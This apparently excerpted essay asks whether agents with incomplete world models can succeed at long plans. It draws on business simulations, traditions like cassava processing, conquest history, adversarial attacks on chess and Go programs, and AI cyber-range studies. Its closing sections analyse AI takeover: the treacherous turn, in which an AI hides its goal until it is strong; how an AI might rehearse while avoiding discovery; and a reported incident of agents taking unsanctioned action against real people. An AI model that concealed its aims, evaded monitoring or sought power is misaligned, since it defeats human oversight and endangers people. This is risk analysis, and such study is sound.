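People also do a lot of work that no computer can check, and complete projects that last years, even though their models of the world are full of gaps. The evidence on this ranges from controlled experiments, which include both successes and failures, to famous stories, which mostly leave out the failures.

### Knowing a few key principles

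Gary and Wood (2011), in *Mental models, decision rules, and performance heterogeneity*, tested how much managers need to understand about their business. Sixty-three MBA students launched a new product in a computer simulation and managed it for 40 quarters. All of them set its price and production capacity, and about half also set a marketing budget and faced a competitor. After three practice rounds, they answered questions about cause and effect, such as whether more orders lead to a larger backlog. They then played three more rounds, and 15 weeks later, 43 of them played another three.

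The average student understood just over half of the relationships. *Unpacking Mental Models through Lab Experiments*, Gary and Wood's slides on the study, reports scores from 0.32 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.56. A score one standard deviation (0.11) higher was associated with 22% to 40% better results. For knowledge of the key principles alone, the corresponding gain was 17% to 38%. These principles concerned how buyers of a new product attract more buyers by word of mouth until few potential customers are left.

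Gary and Wood conclude that managers can achieve superior performance with accurate models of the key principles, even without accurate knowledge of the whole business environment. However, the study measured superior performance relative to other students, and the typical student still went through a boom followed by a bust. Students who understood the key principles may also have understood more of everything else, so the study doesn't show how someone who knew only those principles would do.

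A second experiment in the slides is better evidence that such knowledge causes success, because the researchers randomly chose who received it. Sixty-nine graduate students ran another simulated company. Two groups received a diagram of the main causal relationships, and a third did not. The groups with a diagram scored 0.65 and 0.67 for accuracy and earned average profits of $249 million and $244 million. The third group scored 0.56 and earned an average of $134 million. One diagram also showed time delays, which improved students' knowledge of the delays but made no clear difference to profit.

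People may also make little use of their models when they act. In the product launch simulation in *Mental Models, Decision Making and Performance in Complex Tasks*, Gary and Wood found that a rule using only the product's cost, the order backlog and the previous price accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the prices students set. The complexity of the simulation affected results more than the accuracy of a student's model did.

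### Wrong beliefs that guide long plans

The students saw their profit every quarter, but many plans give no such feedback until the end. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, simulated an organization with this problem. It had to set ten switches, and only one of the 1,024 possible combinations earned a reward. At each step it could flip one switch or leave them all unchanged, without knowing whether it was getting closer.

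The first attempt took more than 1,000 steps on average. The organization then repeated the task from random starting points. It kept an estimate of the value of each possible step and updated the estimate after taking the step:

new value = 0.8 × old value + 0.2 × (reward + 0.9 × value of the best next step).

All values start at zero. If the reward is 1, the first success gives the final step a value of 0.2. When a later attempt reaches the position just before that step, the move that led there gets a value of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. Credit spreads backward from the goal in this way, so the organization learns to recognize promising positions long before it receives the reward.

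The value of 0.036 is far too low, since the true value of that move is 0.9 by the same formula. But every untried move still has a value of zero, so the organization will choose the right move anyway. Its estimates can be very inaccurate as long as they rank the moves correctly.

After 100 attempts, the organization needed about 22 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with about 192 for one that learned only from the final reward, without passing value backward. A perfect organization would need five, because a random starting point has five switches wrong on average, so the better organization still had a poor model. It often wandered at random until it reached a position it recognized, but from then on 92% of its informed moves brought it closer to the goal.

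Even false beliefs could help. In one version, the organization gave credit to the last 30 steps before each success, although many of them had been random wandering. Denrell and colleagues call the resulting beliefs superstitious. At first, this organization improved faster than one that gave credit more cautiously, because following a roundabout route is much quicker than searching at random. But it leveled off at a worse result.

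Knowledge of the steps near the goal mattered most. Replacing the members responsible for positions close to the solution with newcomers who knew nothing slowed the organization more than replacing those responsible for distant positions. The organization could often avoid a distant position where it lacked knowledge, but it had to get through the last few steps.

As Denrell and colleagues acknowledge, their simulated world never changed and contained no opponents. The organization also repeated the same task 100 times. A plan that nobody has tried before is more like the organization's first attempt, which took over 1,000 steps.

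A rough model of a problem can shorten the initial search for a solution. In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) simulated decision-makers whose mental models included only a few features of a complicated problem, and found that these crude models were still a powerful guide to where to start. Suppose a manager facing ten yes-or-no decisions has a rough idea of how three of them work together. The manager can compare eight combinations in advance instead of 1,024, choose the most promising, and settle the other seven decisions by trial and error.

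Some simplifications do harm, and the number of errors in a model is a poor guide to how much. *Consequences of Misspecified Mental Models* (Martignoni, Menon and Siggelkow, 2016) compared simulated managers who overlooked real connections between their decisions with managers who believed in connections that did not exist. The two errors had opposite effects on how much the managers explored, and therefore on their performance. These effects reversed depending on whether the manager controlled all the decisions.

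### Improvement without understanding

A group can also improve something that none of its members fully understands. In 2019, researchers in Lille, France, organized 140 university students into chains of five. Each student had five tries at making a wheel roll faster down a one-meter track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Afterward, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

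In half of the chains, students passed on only settings and speeds. The wheels' average speed in these chains rose from 124 meters per hour on the first student's last try to 146 on the fifth student's, close to the maximum of about 154. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth, so the students' understanding apparently had not improved.

Students in the other chains could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved at about the same rate. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and how they are balanced around it. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because the theory led them to try fewer kinds of wheel.

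Later experiments cast doubt on the claim that understanding did not improve. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a member of a research team in Lyon, points out that every question on the original test offered "no difference" as an answer, although it was never correct. Students who assumed all three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time. When the Lyon team removed that option and used longer tests, understanding rose along with speed.

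*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Wheels again became faster. Test scores had no clear relationship with speed, but participants who built faster wheels wrote better theories. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practiced building wheels but the test asked them to compare wheels. Someone who has seen a fast wheel can more easily write a good theory, so the result doesn't show that good theories produced fast wheels.

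Participants also came with useful intuitions. The weights had 20,736 (12⁴) possible arrangements, and each chain had only 25 tries. "Learners do not tinker at random," Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the original study, told Scientific American in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. The Lille students, for example, avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Together, the three experiments support the claim that a group can succeed with an incomplete understanding, but they do not show that it can succeed with none.

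### Selection over generations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that traditional food processing shows the same thing on a much larger scale. Bitter manioc (cassava) releases cyanide when eaten. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces Henrich's account of the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, who scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but enough poison remains to cause paralysis or other illness years later, so a cook who only boiled the roots would notice nothing wrong for a long time.

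According to Henrich, people copy healthy and successful members of their community, so good recipes spread even if nobody knows why they work. Suppose 100 families each make one random change to a recipe, and one change in 20 is an improvement. The chance that at least one family improves the recipe is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If everyone then copies the healthiest family, the recipe improves in almost every generation. The other 95 or so families end up with a worse recipe, and some people may become ill or even die, but the community can still learn from their mistakes.

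Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans were copying blindly. Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research on Tukanoan manioc, told them that the final waiting period improves the bread's texture and makes it taste more like sourdough, which the Tukanoans prefer. The most laborious steps also have an obvious benefit, since they remove bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Cooks may therefore have had useful feedback at every stage, although none of it concerned long-term poisoning. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans might like the taste only because they are used to it, and suggest testing whether people from other cultures like it too.

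In another of Henrich's examples, a false belief may have been useful. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated the shoulder blade of a caribou and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. If the hunters had kept returning to places where they had succeeded, the caribou could have learned to avoid those places. The cracks were probably close to random, so the ritual may have made the hunters less predictable. Hunters who understood that the bone could not predict anything might have followed their own hunches instead.

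Copied practices can fail when circumstances change. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* notes that cassava reached Africa only in the 17th century, without the knowledge of how to process it, and that poisoning still happens there. A reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's essay quotes the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis he investigated in 1981. Everyone knew that cassava required three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so farmers sold all they had and ate unprocessed roots. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who knows why a technique works can better adapt it to new materials or a new environment.

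### Small steps and delayed effects

In his 1959 essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how officials make policy without a full theory of society. They compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, adopt one, see what happens and adjust. For example, a city that wants more vacant parking spaces can raise the hourly fee by 25 cents every month until enough spaces are vacant. The city only needs to know that higher fees discourage parking, and it can lower the fee if too many drivers stay away.

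People with an inaccurate model can succeed by responding to immediate results if the effects of each decision appear before the next one. In the beer game, which the management scientist John Sterman used to study decision-making, players manage a supply chain in which orders take time to arrive. Denrell and colleagues explain that delays and changing stocks make the feedback misleading, and that players who respond to immediate results cause costly swings.

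Suppose a shop sells 100 cases of beer a week, keeps 100 in stock and waits four weeks for each delivery. Demand then rises permanently to 110. Every week the manager orders 110 cases plus enough to bring the stock back to 100, but forgets about the extra cases already on the way.

| End of week | Cases in stock | Cases ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 120 |
| 4 | 60 | 150 |
| 7 | 120 | 90 |
| 10 | 200 | 10 |
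| 13 | 30 | 180 |
| 14 | None (70 short) | 280 |

The manager checks the stock every week and always corrects in the direction that seems right, but the swings get larger. Ordering 40 extra cases in the first week and a steady 110 after that would have restored the stock by week 5. To do this, the manager only needed to remember the deliveries already on the way, without knowing anything more about customers or breweries.

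The psychologist Dietrich Dörner found that side effects cause similar trouble. He gave volunteers nearly unlimited power to govern simulated towns and regions. In one simulation of a farming region, many of them improved medical care and the food supply, which made the population grow until there was a famine. They had dealt with each problem as it appeared without considering how the solutions would interact.

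Experience does not reliably correct such mistakes. Gary and Wood cite earlier studies in which people making a series of connected decisions did worse than simple rules and soon stopped improving. In their own product-launch exercise, students improved considerably during the three practice rounds but very little afterward. Intelligent people who receive regular feedback can thus keep failing when their model leaves out one delay or side effect.

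### Conquest with little knowledge

Some very dangerous plans have succeeded even though the people behind them knew little about their opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had overthrown the Aztec Empire by 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

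*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats the three men's conquests as possible precedents for an AI takeover, because small groups defeated far larger and richer societies within a few years. Kokotajlo cautions that he is not a historian and that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI.

All three conquerors used local conflicts to gain allies. Kokotajlo calls this crucial to Afonso's success, and in a later discussion he said that local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. These allies knew the country and its politics, so Cortés only had to understand which peoples resented Aztec rule and what they wanted in return for their help. This resembles Gary and Wood's finding about key principles, although a conqueror who misjudged an ally could lose everything.

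Critics replied that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Epidemics from Europe killed a large part of the population of the Americas, and when Cortés returned to the Aztec capital, he found the army's chain of command in ruins. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso in the same way, but he added the condition that the society under attack must already be in disarray, which he considers fairly common. A critic pointed out that Afonso was a weaker precedent because he had captured trading ports rather than whole civilizations. Kokotajlo also admitted a vague worry that all three men had just been lucky.

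### Survivorship bias

When explorers who know little about a country succeed, luck is hard to rule out because people remember successful expeditions better than failed ones. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men who also knew very little about the country, and only four survived. Judging a strategy by its successes alone is called survivorship bias.

The organizational theorist Karl Weick told a story about soldiers lost in a snowstorm in the Alps. One of them found a map, which calmed the group, and they used it to get back to camp. They then discovered that it was a map of the Pyrenees. Weick took the story to mean that even a wrong map can help by getting people to move and pay attention. The story's origin is disputed, since it closely follows a poem by Miroslav Holub, and it may never have happened. If it did, we would still be missing the accounts of any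 soldiers who died following a wrong map.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose most expeditions set out with poor maps because good ones are rare:

| Map | Expeditions | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Good | 50 | 10% | 5 |

Two-thirds of the 15 successful expeditions had poor maps, but a good map made success ten times as likely. A historian who studied only the successes might conclude that maps don't matter.

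Traditions raise the same problem, because we mostly see those of communities that survived. The business simulations and wheel experiments are less vulnerable to it because researchers recorded everyone's results, including the bad ones. But Högberg and colleagues left out tries in which the wheel did not move, so their average speeds are slightly too high. The conquests are still good evidence that a plan can succeed despite great ignorance, but we can't infer from them how often that happens.

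### Which human advantages an AI agent would share

An AI agent would largely share the advantage of borrowed knowledge. Language models learn from a great many recipes and procedures, often with the reasons for them. A Tukanoan child learns how to prepare manioc, but a language model has also read that the preparation removes cyanide. An agent with internet access can look up more or ask people, much as Cortés relied on his allies. But borrowed knowledge is most useful for things that people have done before. An unprecedented plan has no tested recipe, although many of its steps may have one.

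Agents can also make many attempts, and in software they can do so much faster than people can. However, copies of one model are less varied than 100 families. If 100 independent attempts each have a 5% chance of finding an improvement, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but if 100 copies all make the same attempt, the chance is still 5%. Real copies would fall in between, since they make some different choices at random but have the same false beliefs. GPT-5's repeated failures on the same METR tasks show how alike such attempts can be. Developers could add variety by combining different models or giving each copy a different approach.

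Institutions let people use things they don't understand. Someone can send a parcel abroad without understanding aircraft or customs law, and an agent with a bank account could do the same. Institutions also correct people's mistakes, for example when a colleague checks a calculation or a bank questions a payment. An agent doing ordinary work can benefit from these checks, but one with a secret and harmful plan would have to avoid many of them, because anyone who understood the plan well enough to correct it could also report it.

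The manioc growers' community could also survive the failure of some of its families, an advantage that a single agent might lack. Similarly, a company that runs thousands of agents on ordinary tasks can discard the failures and copy what worked. An agent attempting to seize power would have this advantage only if its failed attempts went unnoticed or looked like ordinary accidents.

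## What an intelligent opponent does to an agent with a flawed model

An opponent who notices an agent's failures can exploit them. Published error rates are averages over the situations an agent happens to meet, and an opponent can change which situations the agent meets.

### How steering multiplies errors

Suppose an agent plays a board game and makes a losing mistake in one position out of 10,000. If the opponent moves at random and the agent makes 100 moves per game, only about 1% of games contain a mistake (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰).

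Suppose the opponent has 30 legal moves each turn and can predict the agent's reply to each. If it checks all 30 before choosing, it examines 3,000 positions in a 100-turn game instead of 100. If it looks two of its own moves ahead, it examines about 900 new positions each turn, or 90,000 in a game.

| Opponent | Positions examined | Chance of finding a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 100 | 1% |
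| Checks each possible move | 3,000 | 26% |
| Looks two moves ahead | 90,000 | 99.99% |

The agent is equally accurate in all three cases. The calculation assumes the agent's mistakes are scattered at random among positions, but real mistakes tend to cluster, as they did in the taxi network. A short search could miss a cluster, but an opponent who knows roughly where the cluster is can steer the game toward it from the first move.

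An opponent that cannot predict the agent's replies can look for the agent's mistakes by playing practice games. If it moves at random, it would need about 100 games on average to see one. If the agent always answers the same moves in the same way, the opponent can then replay that game and win every time.

The compounding formula for long plans takes the error rate at each step as given. Against an opponent, that rate depends partly on how good the opponent is at finding errors, so a test without an opponent can't measure it.

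### Provoking illegal moves in chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) measured this effect in 24 small language models that learned chess from lists of moves. Three of the training sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish against weaker and stronger engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

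They trained four models on each set. One learned to predict the next move and another to predict all the legal moves. The other two did the same while also learning to report where the pieces were. The models trained on the largest random set and the two largest sets of purposeful games made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on games they had not seen.

The researchers then had an adversary play White against each model. The adversary made only legal moves, and it succeeded if the model replied with an illegal move or wrongly announced that the game was over. At each turn, the strongest adversary chose the move that made the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows how often the adversary succeeded against two of the models trained to predict the next move.

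| How White chose its moves | Random-game model | Human-game model | Human-game model, unfamiliar opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own preferred moves | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| The moves the model rated least likely | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| The moves most likely to provoke an error | 97% | 39% | 86% |

The random-game model had made legal moves 99.86% of the time in the ordinary test. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 7% of games in which it moved 50 times. The strongest adversary led it to make an illegal move in about 45% of games, compared with 6% when White played the model's preferred moves. The 45% excludes about half of the adversary's successes, in which the model wrongly announced that the game had ended. The games were about equally long with and without the adversary, so it didn't succeed just by giving the model more chances to go wrong.

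The model trained on human games at first seemed much sounder. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was keeping its games in familiar positions, since it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones. To test this, they began some games with random legal moves. The strongest adversary succeeded 67% of the time after ten random moves by each player, 79% after twenty, and 86% after thirty. An agent that normally stays in familiar situations can therefore look reliable until an opponent forces it into unfamiliar ones.

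When White played the moves the model rated least likely, which is how Vafa and colleagues had chosen their adversarial detours, it did about as well as with random moves. The strongest adversary did better because it looked for a particular error instead of relying on unfamiliar moves alone.

More training data made the models harder to beat. Among the next-move models trained on random games, the share of games that the strongest adversary won because the model made an illegal move fell from 84% with 500,000 training games to 70% with 2 million and 45% with 10 million. Games also lasted longer, averaging 21, 28 and 52 moves after the opening. But none of the 24 models was sound, and neither were another 24 built on the LLaMA architecture. Adding some randomness to the models' choices didn't protect them either. The strongest adversary still beat the model trained on 10 million random games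 96% of the time.

The models' ability to report the board had surprisingly little to do with how well they resisted adversaries. A model trained on 10 million random games, and also trained to report the board, identified nearly every square correctly, but the strongest adversary beat it 98% of the time. An adversary that chose moves to make a probe misread the board was much weaker. When it provoked an illegal move from the random-game model, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe reported, so the probe was often right about the relevant facts when the model broke the rules.

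Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes recovered played no causal role in most of the models' choices. In the editing experiments with Othello and the Manhattan taxi, the recovered representations did play a causal role. The results may differ because the chess probes read only the last layer, while the network may rely on a different record of the board in earlier layers. Whether or not that explains the difference, an accurate probe is poor evidence that an agent will perform well against an opponent.

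### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The chess models were small, and nobody had trained them to win. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Go players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check what the copy's network would do in any position, but it could not inspect the network's parameters. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first version won by getting it to pass too early. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and retrained their program. The new version won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training used 14% as much computing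 power as KataGo's.

This program plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. It sees the whole board after every move, so it has all the feedback it could need, but it does not recognize the danger.

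KataGo also has a perfect model of how each move changes the board, because its search applies the rules of the game. Its flaw is in how it judges positions, which matters because it cannot play out every line to the end. Searching longer helped only somewhat. When KataGo examined 10 million possibilities per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of games. The Go study therefore shows that an accurate world model may not be enough to protect an agent, and the chess study is better evidence about what an opponent can do to an agent whose world model is flawed.

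People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. According to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. People who understood its strategy adapted much better and beat both programs.

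### Three attempts to repair it

This mistake is simple but has proved hard to correct. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses and found a way to defeat each.

The first defense came from KataGo's developers, who started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing power as the defense used. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variation on its old strategy. They also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

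For the second defense, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against. But further training produced an attacker that won 90% of games against it, using 26% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of that computing power, won 81% of games, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much.

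The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design's focus on small areas of the board was causing the problem. The new program lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

The rings in these attacks differed in size, location and what lay inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can learn one general way to deal with rings. KataGo instead seems to have learned to handle the particular kinds of ring it had practiced against, much as the Othello network learned separate rules for separate parts of its board. Training an agent on examples of a mistake can therefore leave many similar mistakes for an opponent to find.

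The defenses still had some value. In the alternating training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and the final program was harder to beat when it searched deeply. But an attacker who can keep practicing against a defender that has stopped learning has the advantage, even though a fixed attack takes little computing power to block. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest letting the defending program keep learning while opponents search for its weaknesses.

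### Results from other games

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses elsewhere. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test based on competitive Pokémon battles, programs trained to exploit four strong agents eventually won about 100% of their games against them. One of the agents won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fighting-game agents that defended themselves when people attacked but lost fairly consistently to players who stayed on the defensive and used well-timed low kicks.

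Other agents have held up better. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that stayed at the top of an online strategy game's public ladder for two months and beat the strongest human players. Those players had time to look for weaknesses, so this is good evidence that the agent had none that people could easily find. It is weaker evidence that the agent would hold up against an opponent that could train a program against a copy of it.

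*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker by training programs to exploit it. The programs did well against an early version of the agent and steadily worse against later ones. More training can therefore make an agent harder to exploit, although these programs used a fairly basic learning method, and a stronger one might have found more weaknesses.

### What the opponent needs

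KataGo's opponent could practice against a frozen copy of KataGo and lost nothing when a practice game went badly. Training the opponent took about 2,200 GPU-days. Human defenders facing an AI that was trying to seize power might have no copy of it to practice against and no time to practice.

If a flaw shows up in 1% of encounters, an opponent has about a 5% chance of seeing it in five encounters and a 95% chance in 300. An AI's decisive attempt to seize power might happen only once. The AI could also differ from any version that people had studied, or keep learning during the attempt.

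Before AI developers release an agent, they can place it in the same situation thousands of times, vary one detail and examine its internal activity. What they learn can help people who have no access to the system, just as a Go expert learned to beat KataGo by studying game records. However, the tests have to resemble the situations that matter, and fixing the failures they reveal may leave many variants of those failures.

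Finding an error is also less useful to an opponent if the agent can recover from it. An illegal move ended the game in the chess study, but an agent that types an invalid command usually gets an error message and another try. KataGo's mistake was more serious because the program could not get the captured stones back. To stop a dangerous plan by exploiting an error, defenders would need to find one at a bottleneck, or one that the agent could not detect or undo.

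### AI attackers against active defenders

Researchers have tested these ideas most directly in computer security, where AI agents now carry out long attacks on simulated networks. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The agents started with access to the networks, which were small and undefended. In July, AISI wrote that its simulations still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

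In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 against simulated networks, first without defenders and then with AI agents defending some or all of the computers. The table shows how many hidden markers, called flags, the attacker captured within an hour when Opus 4.6 also ran the defense.

| Network | No defender | One computer defended | All computers defended |
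|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single computer barely helped in the larger network because the attacker could go around it through other computers with the same weaknesses. Defending the whole network removed every route the attacker could find in the time available.

The researchers then used two more realistic exercises from a company that trains military and government teams. In one, an attacker that had taken over all 16 computers when alone took over none against a defender. In the other, the defender reduced the number of captured computers by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed.

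These defenders had large advantages. They knew the layout of the network and had administrator access, and in the more realistic exercises they started 30 minutes early. On the 30-computer network, they stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which in a real company could have shut out customers and employees. The results show that active defense can defeat a capable attacker, but a working organization might not be able to keep operating if it used the same defense.

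A defender's own mistakes can cancel its advantages. In the exercise where Opus 4.6 reduced the damage by 45%, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster. But it failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defender. Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work, made the smaller model, so it had no obvious reason to publicize this failure.

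The defenders won by changing the network so that actions that would have worked earlier no longer did, not by working out where the attacker's world model was wrong. An opponent can therefore make an accurate model out of date as well as exploit a flawed one. Even an attacker whose model was accurate at the start would have had to notice the changes and find another route.

When two opponents both adapt, the advantage may shift back and forth between them. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents revised attacks on robots and defenses against them over eight generations. The robots had to drive 60 meters along a clear road or walk three meters on flat ground. New attacks defeated earlier defenses, and new defenses partly countered those attacks, but some failures persisted. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers began to target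 the defense itself. Each robot had only one eight-generation run, so the study can't show which side would usually win.

Results like these may also become outdated quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend. Defenders can use the same models but benefit only if they adopt them in time.

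### When the AI is the one probing

Human defenders have flawed models too, and an AI could search for those flaws. The Go program KataGo lost to a far weaker adversary that could barely play the game. Similarly, an AI with an incomplete model of society might find a weakness in a bank or a government that the people running it had missed.

Long public use doesn't guarantee that someone has already found such weaknesses. KataGo came out in 2019 and many professional players used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its blind spot before their program did. Institutions have faced human criminals and rivals for much longer, which has presumably exposed many of their weaknesses, but they have far less experience with an opponent that can try thousands of variations on an idea.

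An AI may also be able to learn about an opponent during the encounter. The agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) used the history of earlier poker hands to exploit opponents with various built-in flaws, and it remained competitive against nearly unbeatable players. It played simplified forms of poker in which each hand is short and a new one follows immediately. People and institutions give slower, less regular feedback, and a failed attempt to find a weakness may make them wary.

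Defenders can use AI to probe their own systems before attackers do. In July 2026, AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used leading models to look for security mistakes in a test version of its research platform. They found and fixed several real problems. The staff had an advantage over an outsider because they had full access to the system and permission to search it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine security test. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and investigated. The team could tell that something was wrong without knowing what the agents were planning, but by then the agents had already acted against people outside the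 test.

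## Which AI catastrophes would need an accurate model of the whole world

How much an AI would have to understand about the world depends on the catastrophe. An AI can do serious harm before anyone works out its goal, and some of the worst outcomes that writers on AI risk describe involve no plan. The table compares five cases by how many steps allow only one try, whether errors become apparent in time to correct them, whether opponents respond, and whether the catastrophe requires a plan.

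| Case | Steps with only one try | Do errors show in time? | Do opponents respond? | Does anyone need a plan? | What someone must understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI suddenly seizes power | At least one, which decides the outcome | Often not, because rehearsals risk discovery | Yes, once they notice | Yes, the AI | Its own strength and its opponents' |
| AI systems gain influence step by step | Few until late | Usually | Yes, at first as competitors and regulators | Not at first | The next task or deal |
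| People lose influence without anyone intending it | Possibly none | Quickly for businesses, slowly for everyone else | Yes, but resistance is costly | No | Each system's own job |
| People use AI to attack or seize power | Often at least one | Mostly during preparation | Yes | Yes, the people | The target (people) and the assigned tasks (AI) |
| An attempt fails but does harm | None has to succeed | Often too late | Often only afterward | A bad plan is enough, or none | How to take the first harmful steps |

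None of these cases requires an accurate model of the whole world. A sudden seizure of power comes closest, because it depends most on beliefs that the AI has had little chance to test.

### A sudden seizure of power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called one version of this scenario the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak. If it thinks of a way to reach its goal that people would try to prevent, it may hide the idea until it is too strong to stop. If it already has a decisive advantage, it can act at once.

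An AI that plans to behave well until it can win a conflict with people has to know what behavior will keep their trust and whether it could win. If it is getting stronger and loses little by waiting, a rough estimate of its chances is enough, because it can wait until it would win even if it has overestimated itself. But if its developers may soon replace it, or a rival AI may act first, it has to judge more precisely when to act.

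Carlsmith (2021) says in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a dangerous AI must have "strategic awareness", meaning that the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such an AI could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith also assumes that the AI outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

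This standard is broad but does not require much precision, since people often misjudge such questions too. An AI must also meet it to seek power intelligently, though Carlsmith stresses that an AI could seek power and fail to get it.

Carlsmith lists secrecy as one of the obstacles. Banks, companies and governments monitor their systems, and some projects need factories or laboratories that are hard to hide. An AI may also need trial and error to improve its abilities, some of which can go only as fast as real-world events allow. An AI with a secret plan can't ask many experts whether the plan would work, or try a small version on a real army, without risking discovery.

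Suppose an AI's decisive step would succeed 20% of the time without rehearsal, and each rehearsal removes a fifth of the remaining chance of failure. If rehearsals were safe, 20 of them would raise the chance of success to 99%. But if each one carries a 5% risk of a discovery that ends the plan, the AI's overall chance of success peaks at about 58% after six or seven rehearsals. With a 20% risk, the peak is about 31%.

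An AI that acts in secret can still get some feedback. It can study records of past wars, coups and crimes, and it can do legitimate work that teaches relevant skills. An AI that protects a company's network, for example, will learn how the company responds to intruders. But it can't learn from these sources how people would respond if they knew an AI was trying to seize power, because people have never had to respond to that.

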